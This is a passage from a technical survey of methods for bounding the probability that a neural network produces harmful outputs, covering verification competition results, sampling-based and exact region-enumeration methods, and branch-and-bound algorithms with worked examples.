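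α,β-CROWN, which combines optimised slopes with branch and bound on graphics processors, won in 2026. On the main track it settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions (about 94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 violations found. Its results on five sets show how much its performance depends on the kind of network.

| Question set | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
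| Safety certificates for controllers (cersyve) | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
| Image generators (cGAN) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Fully connected image classifiers (CORA) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 to 3,072 | 152 of 180 |
| Residual image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard its outputs are to bound. The largest image generators have about 18 times as many parameters as the largest residual classifiers, but only five inputs, a distance and four noise values that control the rest of the scene. This is encouraging for generative programs in which a few random draws feed a large network, since they have a similar structure. But each verification problem restricts the five inputs to small ranges, and a bound on a probability would have to cover all their values.

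The boxes for image classifiers are small too. In one set of questions on vision transformers, each colour value of a pixel may change by only 1/255 of its full range. Those transformers are tiny by current standards, with two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters.

Splitting lets the tools prove much more than they could without it. Konstantin Kaulen entered a deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple, that searches for violations and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without any splitting. It found 1,007 violations but only 544 proofs, about a quarter as many proofs as α,β-CROWN. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of splitting, because the people who proposed several of the image sets had first removed questions that plain CROWN could prove.

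Even the best tools can fail on networks trained to be easy to bound. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions about six such classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. About 5% of the questions timed out overall, and 14% did for one wide network. He then picked 60 questions of varied difficulty for the competition, including 18 that had timed out, and α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60.

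Second place went to Vibecheck, a tool that a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code. It settled 3,108 questions and had no answers marked as wrong. Eight of the 13 tools had at least one answer marked as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample. One tool had 955 such answers, mainly because of a bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN had one.

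The organisers can normally detect a false proof only if another tool finds a violation, so they may have missed some errors. They therefore include problem sets with known answers or hidden violations. Rounding can also cause errors, because the proofs usually assume exact arithmetic while computers run networks in finite precision. A property proved by a small margin may therefore fail in use.

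### Sampling the hidden ranges

The lines that bound an undecided ReLU depend on the range of its input, so narrower ranges for the hidden units give a tighter final bound. Marzari and colleagues' PT-LiRPA estimates these ranges by running the network on inputs drawn uniformly at random from the box and recording the smallest and largest value at each hidden unit. It then builds the lines and substitutes backwards as CROWN does. The final bound is sound only with a stated probability, because the samples may miss the extreme values.

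On the two-layer network, estimating the hidden ranges from 10,000 samples raises the lower bound from −42 to −34.4. The exact hidden ranges give −34.55, so the samples slightly missed the extremes. The bound is still valid here because the true minimum is −33, and the slack in the lines exceeds the sampling error.

The paper offers two guarantees. The simpler one, from a 1942 result by Samuel Wilks, covers most of the box but not all of it. If n samples set one end of the output range, then with probability 1 − Rⁿ that end is correct for at least a fraction R of the box. For example, 4,603 samples give 99% confidence that the end is correct for at least 99.9% of the box. Marzari and colleagues use this formula for both ends, although the standard calculation requires about 6,600 samples for the same guarantee on both. If a program draws uniformly from the box, the uncovered fraction is a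 share of the box's probability, so one could add it to the undecided mass. The final bound could still be wrong because of the sampling.

The stronger guarantee covers every input. It widens each range using extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest and smallest values in a sample:

```
extra width = (Y2 − Y1) / ((1 − p)^(−a) − 1)
```

Here Y1 and Y2 are the two smallest sampled values, and the parameter a depends on how the other small values are spaced. The upper end has a matching formula. Each end fails with probability at most p, so in a network with m hidden units all the ranges hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − 2mp.

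This guarantee rests on assumptions that are hard to check. The values near the extreme must follow a particular distribution, and the theory describes the limit of infinitely many samples. Suppose a unit adds up 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a small image, and each is uniform between −1 and 1. Interval propagation finds the sum's exact range, −784 to 784. The standard deviation of the sum is about 16, so even 350,000 samples will almost never include a value beyond ±90. Interval propagation is always exact in the first hidden layer, so any narrower range that sampling gives there is wrong.

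For a network with 1,024 hidden units, 99% confidence overall requires p to be about 0.000005. The paper reports an extra width that averages 8 to 10% of the sampled extreme, but it measured this at p = 0.01. The extra width grows roughly in proportion to 1/p, so the smaller value would make it about 2,000 times as large and leave little of the tightening. Marzari and colleagues state that their later tests achieve 99% confidence for the whole network, but they do not explain how the ranges stay narrow at that level.

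In the reported tests on seven image classifiers, with ten test images each, PT-LiRPA certified pixel changes 1.6 to 3.6 times as large as CROWN did, at a stated confidence of 99%. Randomized smoothing, a probabilistic method that adds noise to the inputs, did better than PT-LiRPA on one of the seven. For one classifier and a single image, Marzari and colleagues also computed the exact range of each of the ten outputs, and PT-LiRPA's ranges contained all ten.

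They then added PT-LiRPA to α,β-CROWN and ran it on questions from earlier competitions. On two sets with 96 questions in total, the sound version did not settle eight questions. The sampling version declared all eight safe and took less than a third of the time. On two easier sets, the two versions gave the same number of safe answers and the same number of unsafe answers. No sound tool in the comparison settled the eight questions, so the tests do not show whether the sampling version was right about them.

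## Exact output probabilities of ReLU networks

Boxes suit a ReLU network badly because the network's slope changes along slanted lines that cut across them. The exact method divides the inputs along those lines instead. Each piece is a linear region, a set of inputs on which the same units are on. The network is a single affine function on each region, so no approximation is needed there.

The method lists the activation patterns, which are the combinations of units that can be on and off together, much as GuBPI lists the paths through a program. The inequalities for each pattern describe a polytope of inputs, and adding the inequality for a harmful output leaves only the inputs that produce one. The probability of harm is the integral of the input density over these remaining regions, summed over all patterns.

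The two-unit example has four patterns:

| Units on | Region | y | Harmful part | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −x1 < x2 < x1 | 2·x1 | trapezoid with x1 > 1/2 | 3/16 |
| First only | x2 ≥ x1 and x2 > −x1 | x1 + x2 | triangle (0, 1), (1, 1), (1/2, 1/2) | 1/16 |
| Second only | x2 ≤ −x1 and x2 < x1 | x1 − x2 | triangle (0, −1), (1, −1), (1/2, −1/2) | 1/16 |
| Neither | x1 ≤ x2 ≤ −x1 | 0 | none | 0 |

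The trapezoid is 1 wide at x1 = 1/2 and 2 wide at x1 = 1, so its area is 3/4. Each triangle has an area of 1/4. Dividing each area by the square's area of 4 gives the last column, which adds up to 5/16.

The same method works for deeper networks, because fixing the pattern of one layer makes the sums in the next layer affine in the inputs. In the two-layer network of the previous section, suppose h1 and h2 are both on. The sum inside g1 is then 4·(2·p + q) − 2·(−3·p + 4·q), or 14·p − 4·q, so "g1 is on" is another linear inequality. Only five of the 16 patterns of the network's four units occur. For instance, if h1 is off and h2 is on, the sum inside g1 is −2·h2, which is negative, so g1 is off. A tool can therefore go through the network layer by layer and use linear programming to discard partial patterns that no input fits.

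### The number of regions and the cost of their volumes

A network with m units has 2ᵐ activation patterns, but with few inputs most of them are impossible. For example, m straight lines cut a plane into at most 1 + m + m(m − 1)/2 pieces. A network with two inputs and one layer of 30 units therefore has at most 466 linear regions, compared with about a billion patterns. With five inputs and one layer of 50 units, there are at most about 2.4 million regions. If a layer has no more units than there are inputs, all its patterns can occur. Each further layer may cut every piece again.

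The number of patterns that occur in real networks can differ greatly, even between networks with the same architecture. *StarV* (Tran, Choi and colleagues) analysed the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs and six layers of 50 units. For one safety property of one network, the tool found 376,352 output sets, one for each pattern that occurs, in 21 minutes on 16 processor cores. For another property of a second network, it found only 500. The first property allows the other aircraft to be at any angle, while the second confines the angles to a narrow range. A program that draws its inputs from a wide distribution resembles the first case.

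The next step is to compute the volume of each piece. An exact volume is useful for rare outcomes. In Kirkeby's program that adds four uniform draws, the total is below −3 only in one corner of a four-dimensional cube. This event has probability exactly 1/384, which 10,000 boxes bounded only loosely. But when a plane cuts a cube at a general position, the classical formula for the volume has one term for each corner of the cube, so it has 16 terms for four inputs and more than a million for twenty. A linear region can also have hundreds of faces.

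### Counting unsafe inputs

Methods that avoid listing the regions are unlikely to be fast in the worst case. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) prove in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* that counting a network's unsafe inputs is #P-complete when the inputs lie on a finite grid, such as the numbers a computer can represent. The class #P contains problems that ask how many solutions a puzzle has, where each solution is easy to check. A fast method for any #P-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in #P.

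The proof builds on an encoding of 3-SAT as a network, similar to the one in the previous section. Each satisfying assignment corresponds to exactly one unsafe input, so counting the unsafe inputs also counts the satisfying assignments.

With continuous draws, such isolated inputs would have probability zero. To avoid this, one can place two ReLU units in front of each input to turn a uniform draw between 0 and 1 into 0 if it is below one half and 1 if it is above, except in a very thin strip around one half. Each of the 2ⁿ assignments to n variables then has a probability of almost exactly 1/2ⁿ, so multiplying the probability of harm by 2ⁿ and rounding gives the number of solutions.

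Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, also conclude that computing output probabilities is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in #P. They add that this does not settle which problems people can solve in practice. The theorem also concerns exact answers, so it doesn't exclude a fast method that always returns an interval of width 0.01. Such an interval would be tight enough for the example but useless for a harm with a probability of one in a million.

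Marzari and colleagues built an exact counter. It uses a verifier to check whether a box contains an unsafe input and whether it contains a safe one, and halves the box if it contains both. On networks with two hidden layers of 32 units, this took more than three hours with two inputs and did not finish within 24 hours with five. Their faster, randomised method repeatedly halves the box and keeps one half at random until the box is small, then does an exact count and scales it up. On a network where 20.78% of inputs were unsafe, it returned an interval of 19.7% to 22.6% in 42 minutes, compared with 234 for the exact counter. The interval has a stated confidence of 99%, so it is not a sound bound.

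### Probabilistic stars

StarV relies on a way of storing linear regions that makes the layer-by-layer calculation cheap. Tran (2025), in *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems*, defines a probabilistic star, or ProbStar, by a centre c, some vectors v called generators, a set of linear conditions, and a normal distribution for the coefficients α:

```
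set:          c + α1·v1 + ... + αk·vk,   with C·α ≤ d
probability:  Pr(C·α ≤ d),               with α normally distributed
```

Without the distribution, this is a star set. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) proves that multiplying a star set by a layer's weights changes only its centre and generators, and that cutting it with an inequality only adds a condition on α.

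In the two-unit example, with uniform coefficients in place of normal ones, α1 and α2 are the two draws. After the first layer's weights, the set is α1·(1, 1) + α2·(1, −1). For the pattern with only the first unit on, the tool would add the conditions α1 + α2 > 0 and α1 − α2 ≤ 0 and set the second coordinate to zero. The network's output is then α1 + α2, and it is harmful if it also meets the condition α1 + α2 > 1. Because the coefficients still stand for the original draws, no correlation is lost, and the probability of the harmful set equals that of the matching inputs. This avoids working out the density of y, which would be awkward because y is exactly zero on a quarter of the square.

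A normal distribution has no largest or smallest value, so StarV truncates it to a bounded set of inputs. A sound bound for the full distribution must count the probability outside that set as undecided.

### Finding regions from actual inputs

*Probabilistic symbolic analysis of neural networks* (Converse, Filieri and colleagues, 2020) presents SpaceScanner, a tool that runs the network on a concrete input and records the constraints that describe the network's response. These constraints define the region of all inputs with that response. The tool rejects further inputs whose response it has already recorded. A separate procedure computes the probability of the regions found so far, so the user can stop at any time and still have a sound probability interval.

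Suppose the first input in the example turns both units on. That region has probability 1/4, of which 3/16 is harmful. The other 3/4 is unexplored, so the probability of harm lies between 3/16 and 15/16. Adding the two regions with one active unit narrows the interval to [5/16, 9/16], and after the last region both ends are 5/16. A random input is more likely to fall in a high-probability region, so this kind of search tends to find those regions early. It works less well if the probability is spread thinly over hundreds of thousands of regions.

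### Weighted model integration

The program's own branches also create regions, and its conditioning statements weight them unequally. *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration* (Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani, 2024) handles all of these in one formalism. The user writes the problem as a logical formula over true-or-false variables and linear inequalities, together with a weight function. A ReLU can be written this way because it is an if-then-else statement with a linear condition. Each consistent way of making the parts of the formula true or false corresponds to a polytope, and the weighted model integral is the sum of the weight function's integrals over these polytopes. A conditional probability is the ratio of two weighted model integrals.

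One of their examples amounts to a small program. It draws x and y uniformly between 0 and 1 and tosses a fair coin A, and it discards the run if A is true and x + y exceeds 1. It multiplies the weight by x if x + y is at most 1, and by y if A is false. Three regions remain:

- A is true and x + y ≤ 1. The weight is x, and its integral is 1/6.
- A is false and x + y ≤ 1. The weight is x·y, and its integral is 1/24.
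- A is false and x + y > 1. The weight is y, and its integral is 1/3.

The total is 13/24, so the probability of A given the observations is (1/6)/(13/24) = 4/13. Conditioning works the same way in the two-unit example. If the program weighted each run by 1 + x1, the weight would integrate to 25/12 over the harmful runs and 4 over all runs, so the probability of harm would rise from 5/16 to 25/48, about 0.52.

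This is the exact method that comes closest to handling a whole generative program with a network inside. The distribution over inputs can itself be a learned model, such as a decision tree that stores a density. The method still has to enumerate the regions, and Morettin and colleagues devote much of their paper to reducing that work. They extend bound propagation to every kind of model that the formalism supports, and split the search into separate problems.

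### Leaving regions out

Any of these methods can produce bounds instead of an exact value if it skips some regions and counts their probability as undecided mass. StarV has a mode that drops any intermediate set whose probability is below a user-chosen threshold, before later layers can split it further. On the property with 376,352 output sets, a threshold of 0.00001 cut the number of sets to 4,874 and the time from 21 minutes to under four, but it widened the result from a single value of about 0.000009 to an interval from 0.000004 to 0.054. Each dropped set has negligible probability, but more than 5,000 of them together account for the upper bound. Dropping sets by probability therefore works far better for likely harms than for rare ones.

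A tool can instead keep every region but stop dividing before the network is linear on every region. *BaB-prob* splits on one unit at a time and uses linear bounds for the rest. It always continues with the branch that has the widest gap between its lower and upper probability bounds. In the two-unit example, with slope 1 for the lower lines, the unsplit network satisfies 2·x1 ≤ y ≤ x1 + 2, which puts the probability of harm between 0.25 and 1. Splitting on the first unit narrows this to between 0.281 and 0.667, and splitting both halves on the second gives 5/16. On a larger network, the user can stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough to answer the question.

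### Normal distributions over polytopes

For uniform draws, the areas in the example are fractions that can be checked by hand. Normal draws leave the regions unchanged but make the final integral harder. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) gives an exact expression for the probability that a network applies a particular affine function when the inputs follow a normal distribution or a mixture of normals. For a fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the sums inside the units are affine functions of the inputs, so they are jointly normal when the inputs are. The probability of the pattern is the probability that each sum has the required sign, known as an orthant probability.

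If x1 and x2 in the example came from the standard normal distribution, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 would be independent, and the probability of harm could be computed from values of the one-dimensional normal distribution function. It would be about 0.453. With many inequalities at arbitrary angles, no such reduction exists in general. Standard algorithms, such as Alan Genz's, average over randomly placed points and estimate the error statistically, so the final probability is an estimate even though the regions are exact.

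Morettin and colleagues state that most exact solvers for weighted model integration accept densities made of polynomial pieces, and that a Monte Carlo procedure can handle normal densities if it has statistical guarantees. Polynomials can approximate a normal density as closely as desired, but a sound result requires one polynomial above the density and another below it.

Errors also add up over the regions. In StarV's large ACAS Xu case, 80,621 of the output sets contain unsafe outputs. An error of one billionth in each set's probability could shift the total by 0.00008, about nine times the reported probability.

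Tran and colleagues say their exact mode computes the precise probability, but two of their results raise doubts. In the large case, a simulation with 10 million samples estimated the probability of harm at 0.0000004, which corresponds to four unsafe samples. The exact mode's value of 0.000009 implies about 90, a difference far too large for chance if both calculations used the same input distribution. On the property with 500 output sets, the mode that drops unlikely sets gave bounds of 0.98497 and 0.98531, but the exact mode gave 0.98657, which is above the upper bound. The paper explains neither discrepancy. Errors in numerical integration or in counting the dropped probability could be responsible.

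Simulation is also an unreliable check on some parts of a distribution. *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution* (2025) derives guaranteed bounds on the distribution function of a network's output when the inputs follow a normal distribution or a mixture of normals. Over several ranges of the output, estimates from simulations with many samples fell outside these bounds, as did those of a competing method by Krapf and colleagues.

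Boxes avoid the integration problem when their sides line up with the axes of the normal distribution. The probability of such a box is a product of one-dimensional probabilities, each computed from the error function, which software can evaluate with proven bounds on rounding error. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* uses these boxes for this reason. However, boxes leave some probability mass undecided along every slanted boundary.

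## Bounding output probabilities by splitting the input space

A grid of equal boxes places most of them far from the boundary between harmful and safe inputs, where one large box could replace many small ones. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) presents an algorithm that starts with the whole input space as a single box and splits only the boxes that the bounds on the network leave undecided. The paper was presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, and the figures below are from its January 2025 preprint.

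### The algorithm

```
harmful = 0,  safe = 0,  undecided = {the whole input space}
repeat:
    take the undecided box with the largest probability
    bound the network's output on that box
    if every output is harmful:  add the box's probability to harmful
    if every output is safe:     add the box's probability to safe
    otherwise:                   cut the box in two and keep both halves
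    report:  harmful ≤ probability of harm ≤ 1 − safe
```

The algorithm processes the most probable box first because settling it would narrow the interval most. Boetius and colleagues adapted this rule from FairSquare, a 2017 fairness checker, and process many boxes at once.

In the two-unit example with linear bounds, the algorithm always cuts the longer side of a box, or x1 if the sides are equal. The bounds cannot show that the whole square is safe or harmful, and they cannot classify either half after a cut at x1 = 0. Cutting both halves at x2 = 0 gives four quarters. The two on the left are safe, which adds 1/2 to the safe total. The two on the right are undecided, so the algorithm cuts them at x1 = 1/2. The outer pieces are harmful, which adds 1/4 to the harmful total, and the inner pieces remain undecided. After bounding 11 boxes, the algorithm has shown that the probability of a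 harmful output lies in [1/4, 1/2].

With linear bounds, a grid of 16 equal boxes gives the same interval, [4/16, 8/16]. With interval propagation, it gives [2/16, 8/16], because interval propagation loses correlation and leaves two harmful boxes next to the x1 axis undecided. Using 11 boxes instead of 16 is a small saving, but the saving grows as the boxes shrink. For example, the boundary crosses only 10 of the 400 boxes in the earlier grid.

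Where the algorithm cuts also affects how fast the interval narrows. The rule that Boetius and colleagues found fastest tries a cut along each input, computes quick interval bounds on the resulting halves and selects the cut that brings a half closest to being settled. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* instead runs the network on sampled inputs near the safety boundary and fits a regression tree, a sequence of cuts that separates high outputs from low ones. In the example, such a tree might cut at x1 = 1/2 straight away, and the linear bounds would then settle a quarter of the square. The algorithm uses the samples only to choose where to cut, so an unlucky sample can slow it down but cannot make the final interval wrong. The paper reports a clear improvement over earlier tools on benchmarks that include ACAS Xu and a rocket-landing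 controller.

### Distributions and conditions

The algorithm needs the exact probability of each box, which is easy to compute for independent draws and for mixtures of such distributions. It can also handle Bayesian networks, in which the distribution of each variable depends on the values of others. For correlated normal draws, the probability of a box has no closed formula, so one starts from independent standard normal draws and adds the linear map that correlates them as an extra layer at the front of the network.

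Unbounded random inputs need no truncation. The algorithm splits such an input at 0, then at 1, 2, 4 and so on. The outermost piece stays in the undecided mass but soon becomes too improbable for the algorithm to select.

Boetius and colleagues also handle conditions that discard a run unless a linear inequality holds. They bound the probability that a run is harmful and survives, bound the probability that a run survives, and divide the first by the second. Suppose the example program discards every run in which x1 + x2 is negative. The exact probability of harm among the surviving runs is then 1/2. On the 16 boxes with linear bounds, the probability that a run is harmful and survives lies between 3/16 and 7/16, and the probability that a run survives lies between 6/16 and 10/16. Dividing gives a lower bound of 0.3 and an upper bound of 7/6, which is uninformative because a probability cannot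 exceed 1. The division ignores the correlation between the two probabilities. For the upper bound, it divides the largest value of the first by the smallest value of the second, although every harmful surviving run counts toward both.

Rewriting the quotient tightens the bounds somewhat. If h is the probability mass of harmful surviving runs and s the mass of safe surviving runs, the probability of harm among surviving runs is h/(h + s), where s lies between 1/16 and 6/16. The smallest h with the largest s gives 1/3, and the largest h with the smallest s gives 7/8. This interval is still much wider than the one for the program without the condition, because the boxes that the line x1 + x2 = 0 crosses add to the undecided mass and the division magnifies the remaining uncertainty.

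### Soundness, completeness and rounding

The soundness theorem needs only valid bounds on the network. The interval then contains the true probability after every step, so the user can stop at any time. The completeness theorem states that both ends of the interval converge to the true probability under four conditions:

- The bounds on the network's output close in on a single value as the box shrinks to a point. Interval propagation and CROWN both have this property.
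- The algorithm eventually cuts every input that still has a range.
- It eventually selects every undecided box that has positive probability. The likeliest-first rule ensures this, because repeated cuts make the competing boxes ever less likely.
- The output equals the harm threshold with probability zero.

The last condition can fail because a ReLU network may be constant over a whole region, as in the example, where y = 0 on a quarter of the square. If the constant equals the threshold, bounds of any nonzero width lie on both sides of it, and the region may never be decided. Boetius and colleagues suggest moving the threshold by a tiny amount. A network has only finitely many flat regions, so there is always a nearby threshold that equals none of their values.

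Getting a yes-or-no answer requires one more assumption, that the true probability differs from the threshold being tested. If the question is whether the probability of harm in the example is at most 5/16, the interval closes in on 5/16 from both sides and may never rule out either answer. With a threshold of 0.32, the upper bound eventually falls below the threshold and the answer is yes.

The theorem gives no rate of convergence. It also doesn't cover the cutting rule that the experiments used, since that rule might go on indefinitely without cutting along one of the inputs. Boetius and colleagues report that periodically cutting the longest side satisfies the theorem and performs about as well.

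Both theorems assume exact arithmetic. Boetius and colleagues do not treat floating-point error, though they expect that the method could accommodate it. The error matters most for rare harms. If a program stores the harmful total in single precision, a common format for neural networks, neighbouring numbers near 0.5 are about 0.00000006 apart. Adding a box with probability 0.00000004 to a total of 0.5 therefore raises the total by 0.00000006. Over a million boxes, such errors could push the computed lower bound above the true probability. Rounding every box probability and both totals down would prevent this, provided that the bounds on the network also allow for rounding.

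### Results on aircraft and census networks

Results for three of the five-input ACAS Xu networks show how the interval narrows with time. Boetius and colleagues used a desktop computer without a graphics processor to bound the share of inputs for which each network violates a safety property. ProVe_SLR, a later and faster relative of the exact counter by Marzari and colleagues, computed the exact values on more powerful hardware.

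| Network | After 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact value | Time for exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N4,3 | 0.17–2.92% | 0.61–2.26% | 1.12–1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
| N4,9 | 0.00–3.31% | 0.00–1.55% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| N5,8 | 0.90–4.13% | 1.55–3.10% | 1.97–2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

Ten seconds are enough to prove that N4,3 violates the property on some inputs but on fewer than 3% of them. On N4,3 and N5,8, going from one minute to one hour narrowed the interval by a factor of only about 2.6. At that rate, each further halving would take about twenty times as long, and running time rises steeply with the number of input variables. Relative to the true probability, the bounds are loosest for N4,9, which has the rarest violation. Its upper bound after an hour is almost twice the true value.

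The algorithm is much faster when few inputs vary. Another test on ACAS Xu varied only two of the five inputs, by at most 5% of their range, and bounded the probability of each of the five possible outputs around 25 reference points. The 125 problems took an average of 21 seconds each, with a median of 6 seconds. Converse and colleagues had reported an average of 33 minutes for SpaceScanner on faster hardware. The comparison is approximate because SpaceScanner's code isn't public and Boetius and colleagues had to choose their own reference points at random.

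They also built a benchmark, MiniACSIncome, to find the algorithm's limits. Its neural networks predict from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The task is to check whether a network predicts this higher income for women nearly as often as for men, with a ratio of 0.8 as a common cut-off. The inputs follow a Bayesian network fitted to the data, which is in effect a small generative program with discrete draws. The benchmark has eight versions, with one to eight input variables, and each version's neural network has a single layer of ten units.

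The algorithm settled every version with up to seven variables in less than 30 minutes, but it did not settle the version with eight within the one-hour limit. Trying every combination of values was faster for up to three variables but slower beyond that, since four variables already allow 38,000 combinations and eight allow 2.4 billion. The algorithm stops as soon as its bounds put the ratio on one side of the cut-off, so the interval may still be wide when it settles a question.

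With four variables, network size hardly affected the running time, even with layers of up to 10,000 units or with ten layers of ten units. Boetius and colleagues caution that larger networks brought no benefit on this task, so their decision boundaries may be no more complicated than those of small ones. Larger networks could well take longer on harder tasks.

### Taking the probability of the linear bounds

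The algorithm ignores information about the boxes it leaves undecided. On the box where x1 lies between 0 and 1/2 and x2 between 1/2 and 1, linear bound propagation shows that y equals x1 + x2, so exactly half of the box is harmful. Yet the whole box counts as undecided. PROVEN, which Lily Weng and colleagues published in 2019, uses the linear functions themselves:

```
if  L(x) ≤ y(x) ≤ U(x)  for every possible input x, then
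P(L(x) > 1)  ≤  P(y > 1)  ≤  P(U(x) > 1)
```

PROVEN does this once for all inputs together. Doing it separately on each of the 16 boxes in the example gives much tighter bounds than all-or-nothing counting. The four boxes with x1 above 1/2 contribute 4/16, and the box just described and its mirror image contribute exactly 1/32 each, so the lower bound is 5/16, the true value. The upper bound is loose only because the upper function exceeds 1 on a small triangle in each of the two boxes next to the x1 axis with x1 between 0 and 1/2. Each triangle has probability 1/96, so the upper bound is 1/3. The undecided mass falls from 0.25 to about 0.02 with the same 16 boxes. However, the method requires integrating over boxes with slanted cuts, which takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs.

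Without boxes, the integral can be easy even with thousands of inputs. If the draws are normal, a linear function of them is also normal, so its probability of exceeding a threshold is a one-dimensional calculation. For independent draws with limited ranges, PROVEN relies on Hoeffding's inequality. If a sum of independent terms has terms with ranges of width r1 to rn, the inequality is

```
P(sum − average ≥ t)  ≤  exp(−2·t² / (r1² + ... + rn²))
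```

Suppose a network's upper linear function is the sum of 784 independent pixel values, each uniform between −1 and 1. The sum can reach 784, so a method that requires safety for every input must allow for that value. Hoeffding's inequality shows that the probability of the sum exceeding 148 is below one in a million, and the true probability is far smaller. Independent noise in many inputs mostly cancels out, so a large number of inputs can help a probabilistic bound.

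PROVEN cannot tighten its probability bounds with more computing time, so they stay loose if its linear functions are loose. *BaB-prob* removes this limit by splitting on whether ReLU units are on or off. For units beyond the first layer, the boundary between on and off is bent, so the method encloses each unit's input between two linear functions. Network inputs for which these functions have opposite signs could belong to either side of the split, and they loosen the bounds on both. *BaB-prob* therefore computes the probability of such inputs for each unit before deciding where to split.

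One version of the method works through the layers in order. It only splits units whose input is exactly linear given the earlier splits, so no inputs are ambiguous. The other version ranks the units by how much a split is likely to tighten the bounds, then splits the highest-ranked unit whose probability of ambiguity is low enough.

The experiments compared both versions with PROVEN (re-implemented because its code is not public) and the box-splitting algorithm. Each question was whether a network's output stays within specification with at least 95% probability when normally distributed noise disturbs its input. The time limit was two minutes per question. The table gives the share of questions settled for five sets from the 2025 verification competition.

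| Question set | Inputs | PROVEN | Boetius and colleagues | *BaB-prob*, layer by layer | *BaB-prob*, by ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| linearizeNN | 4 | 20% | 100% | 95% | 82% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% | 48% |
| safeNLP | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99% | 99.8% |
| CORA image classifiers | 784 to 3,072 | 19% | 17% | 59% | 34% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 3,072 | 49% | 7% | 52% | 57% |

Box splitting works best with four or five inputs, and unit splitting with thirty or more. On image classifiers, even the 2019 method takes a fraction of a second and usually does at least as well as box splitting. The cersyve controllers are an exception to the pattern. They also have few inputs, but *BaB-prob* settled every question about them, compared with 92% for box splitting. For a program that passes a few random draws to a network, box splitting is the natural choice unless the network is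 small enough for unit splitting to finish.

*BaB-prob* is sound in theory, but the bounds in its experiments were not, because the tool estimated integrals by sampling. Computing them exactly over so many noisy inputs would have taken too long. For nearly all questions, the tool reached a confidence above 99.99%, but plain sampling could do the same with much less computation. If the true probability of staying within specification were below 95%, 180 noisy inputs would all pass less than once in 10,000 attempts. So 180 passes in a row show with 99.99% confidence that the probability is at least 95%, without any analysis of the network. The experiments show how few splits the method needs, but it would need a guaranteed way to compute the integrals to offer more certainty than sampling.

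### Bounds on the whole output distribution

The choice of harm threshold is often somewhat arbitrary. Someone who moves it has to start these algorithms again, or at least re-examine every box. Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks*, bound the probability that the output is at most t for every t at once. In the two-unit example, this gives a formula that can be worked out by hand. For t between 0 and 2,

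```
P(y > t) = (3 − 2·t + t²/4) / 4
```

At t = 1 this is 5/16, at t = 1.5 it is about 0.14, and at t = 2 it is zero.

Like the other exact methods, this one cuts the linear regions of a ReLU network at the threshold t. It then divides what remains into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three). If the input density is piecewise polynomial, a known formula gives the exact integral over each simplex. For any other continuous density, the method uses piecewise polynomials as lower and upper bounds. The input must have a bounded range, so a normal distribution has to be truncated first.

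Smooth activation functions such as tanh must first be enclosed between two piecewise linear functions. Where the activation function bends upwards, a chord between two of its points lies above it and a tangent lies below it. Where it bends downwards, the reverse holds. Joining many short chords and tangents gives an upper and a lower piecewise linear function, each equivalent to a few ReLU units. Replacing every tanh unit with these functions produces one ReLU network whose output is never below the original's and another whose output is never above it. The exact calculation on these two networks then gives lower and upper bounds on the original distribution.

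Kofnov and colleagues prove that the bounds converge to the true distribution at every output value where the distribution does not jump. In the example, the only exception is zero, which the network outputs on its flat part. The box method can fail at zero too.

The experiments used small networks with one to three uncertain inputs. For a network with layers of 32, 16 and 8 units and one uncertain input, the average gap between the upper and lower bounds was 0.013. Across all the experiments, the average gap ranged from 0.00008 to 0.076. The method enumerates linear regions, so it shares the computational demands of the exact methods, and Kofnov and colleagues name larger networks as a goal for future work.

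### Comparison with sampling

Suppose the probability of harm must be below one in a million. If it is actually one in a million or more, the chance that n independent runs are all safe is at most (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ. This falls to 5% at about three million runs, so three million safe runs certify the requirement with 95% confidence. The number doesn't depend on how many draws the program makes or how large its network is, although each run of a larger network takes longer. For 99.9999% confidence, it rises only to about 14 million. If one run is harmful, 95% confidence requires about 4.7 million runs instead of three million.

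The ACAS Xu intervals above are too wide to prove an upper bound of one in a million, which requires an undecided mass smaller than that. After an hour, the undecided mass for the three networks was between 0.21% and 0.63%, at least 2,000 times too large.

More elaborate statistical methods do not always use their samples well. Boetius and colleagues compared their box-splitting intervals with those of ε-ProVe, a tool by Marzari and colleagues that provides upper bounds with 99.9% confidence. Box splitting was both faster and tighter in 13 of 36 cases. For N4,3, ε-ProVe gave an upper bound of 3.61% after 65 seconds, while box splitting proved a bound of 2.92% with certainty after 10 seconds. Plain sampling would have done far better than either here, since 100,000 random inputs estimate a share of 1.43% to within about 0.07 percentage points.

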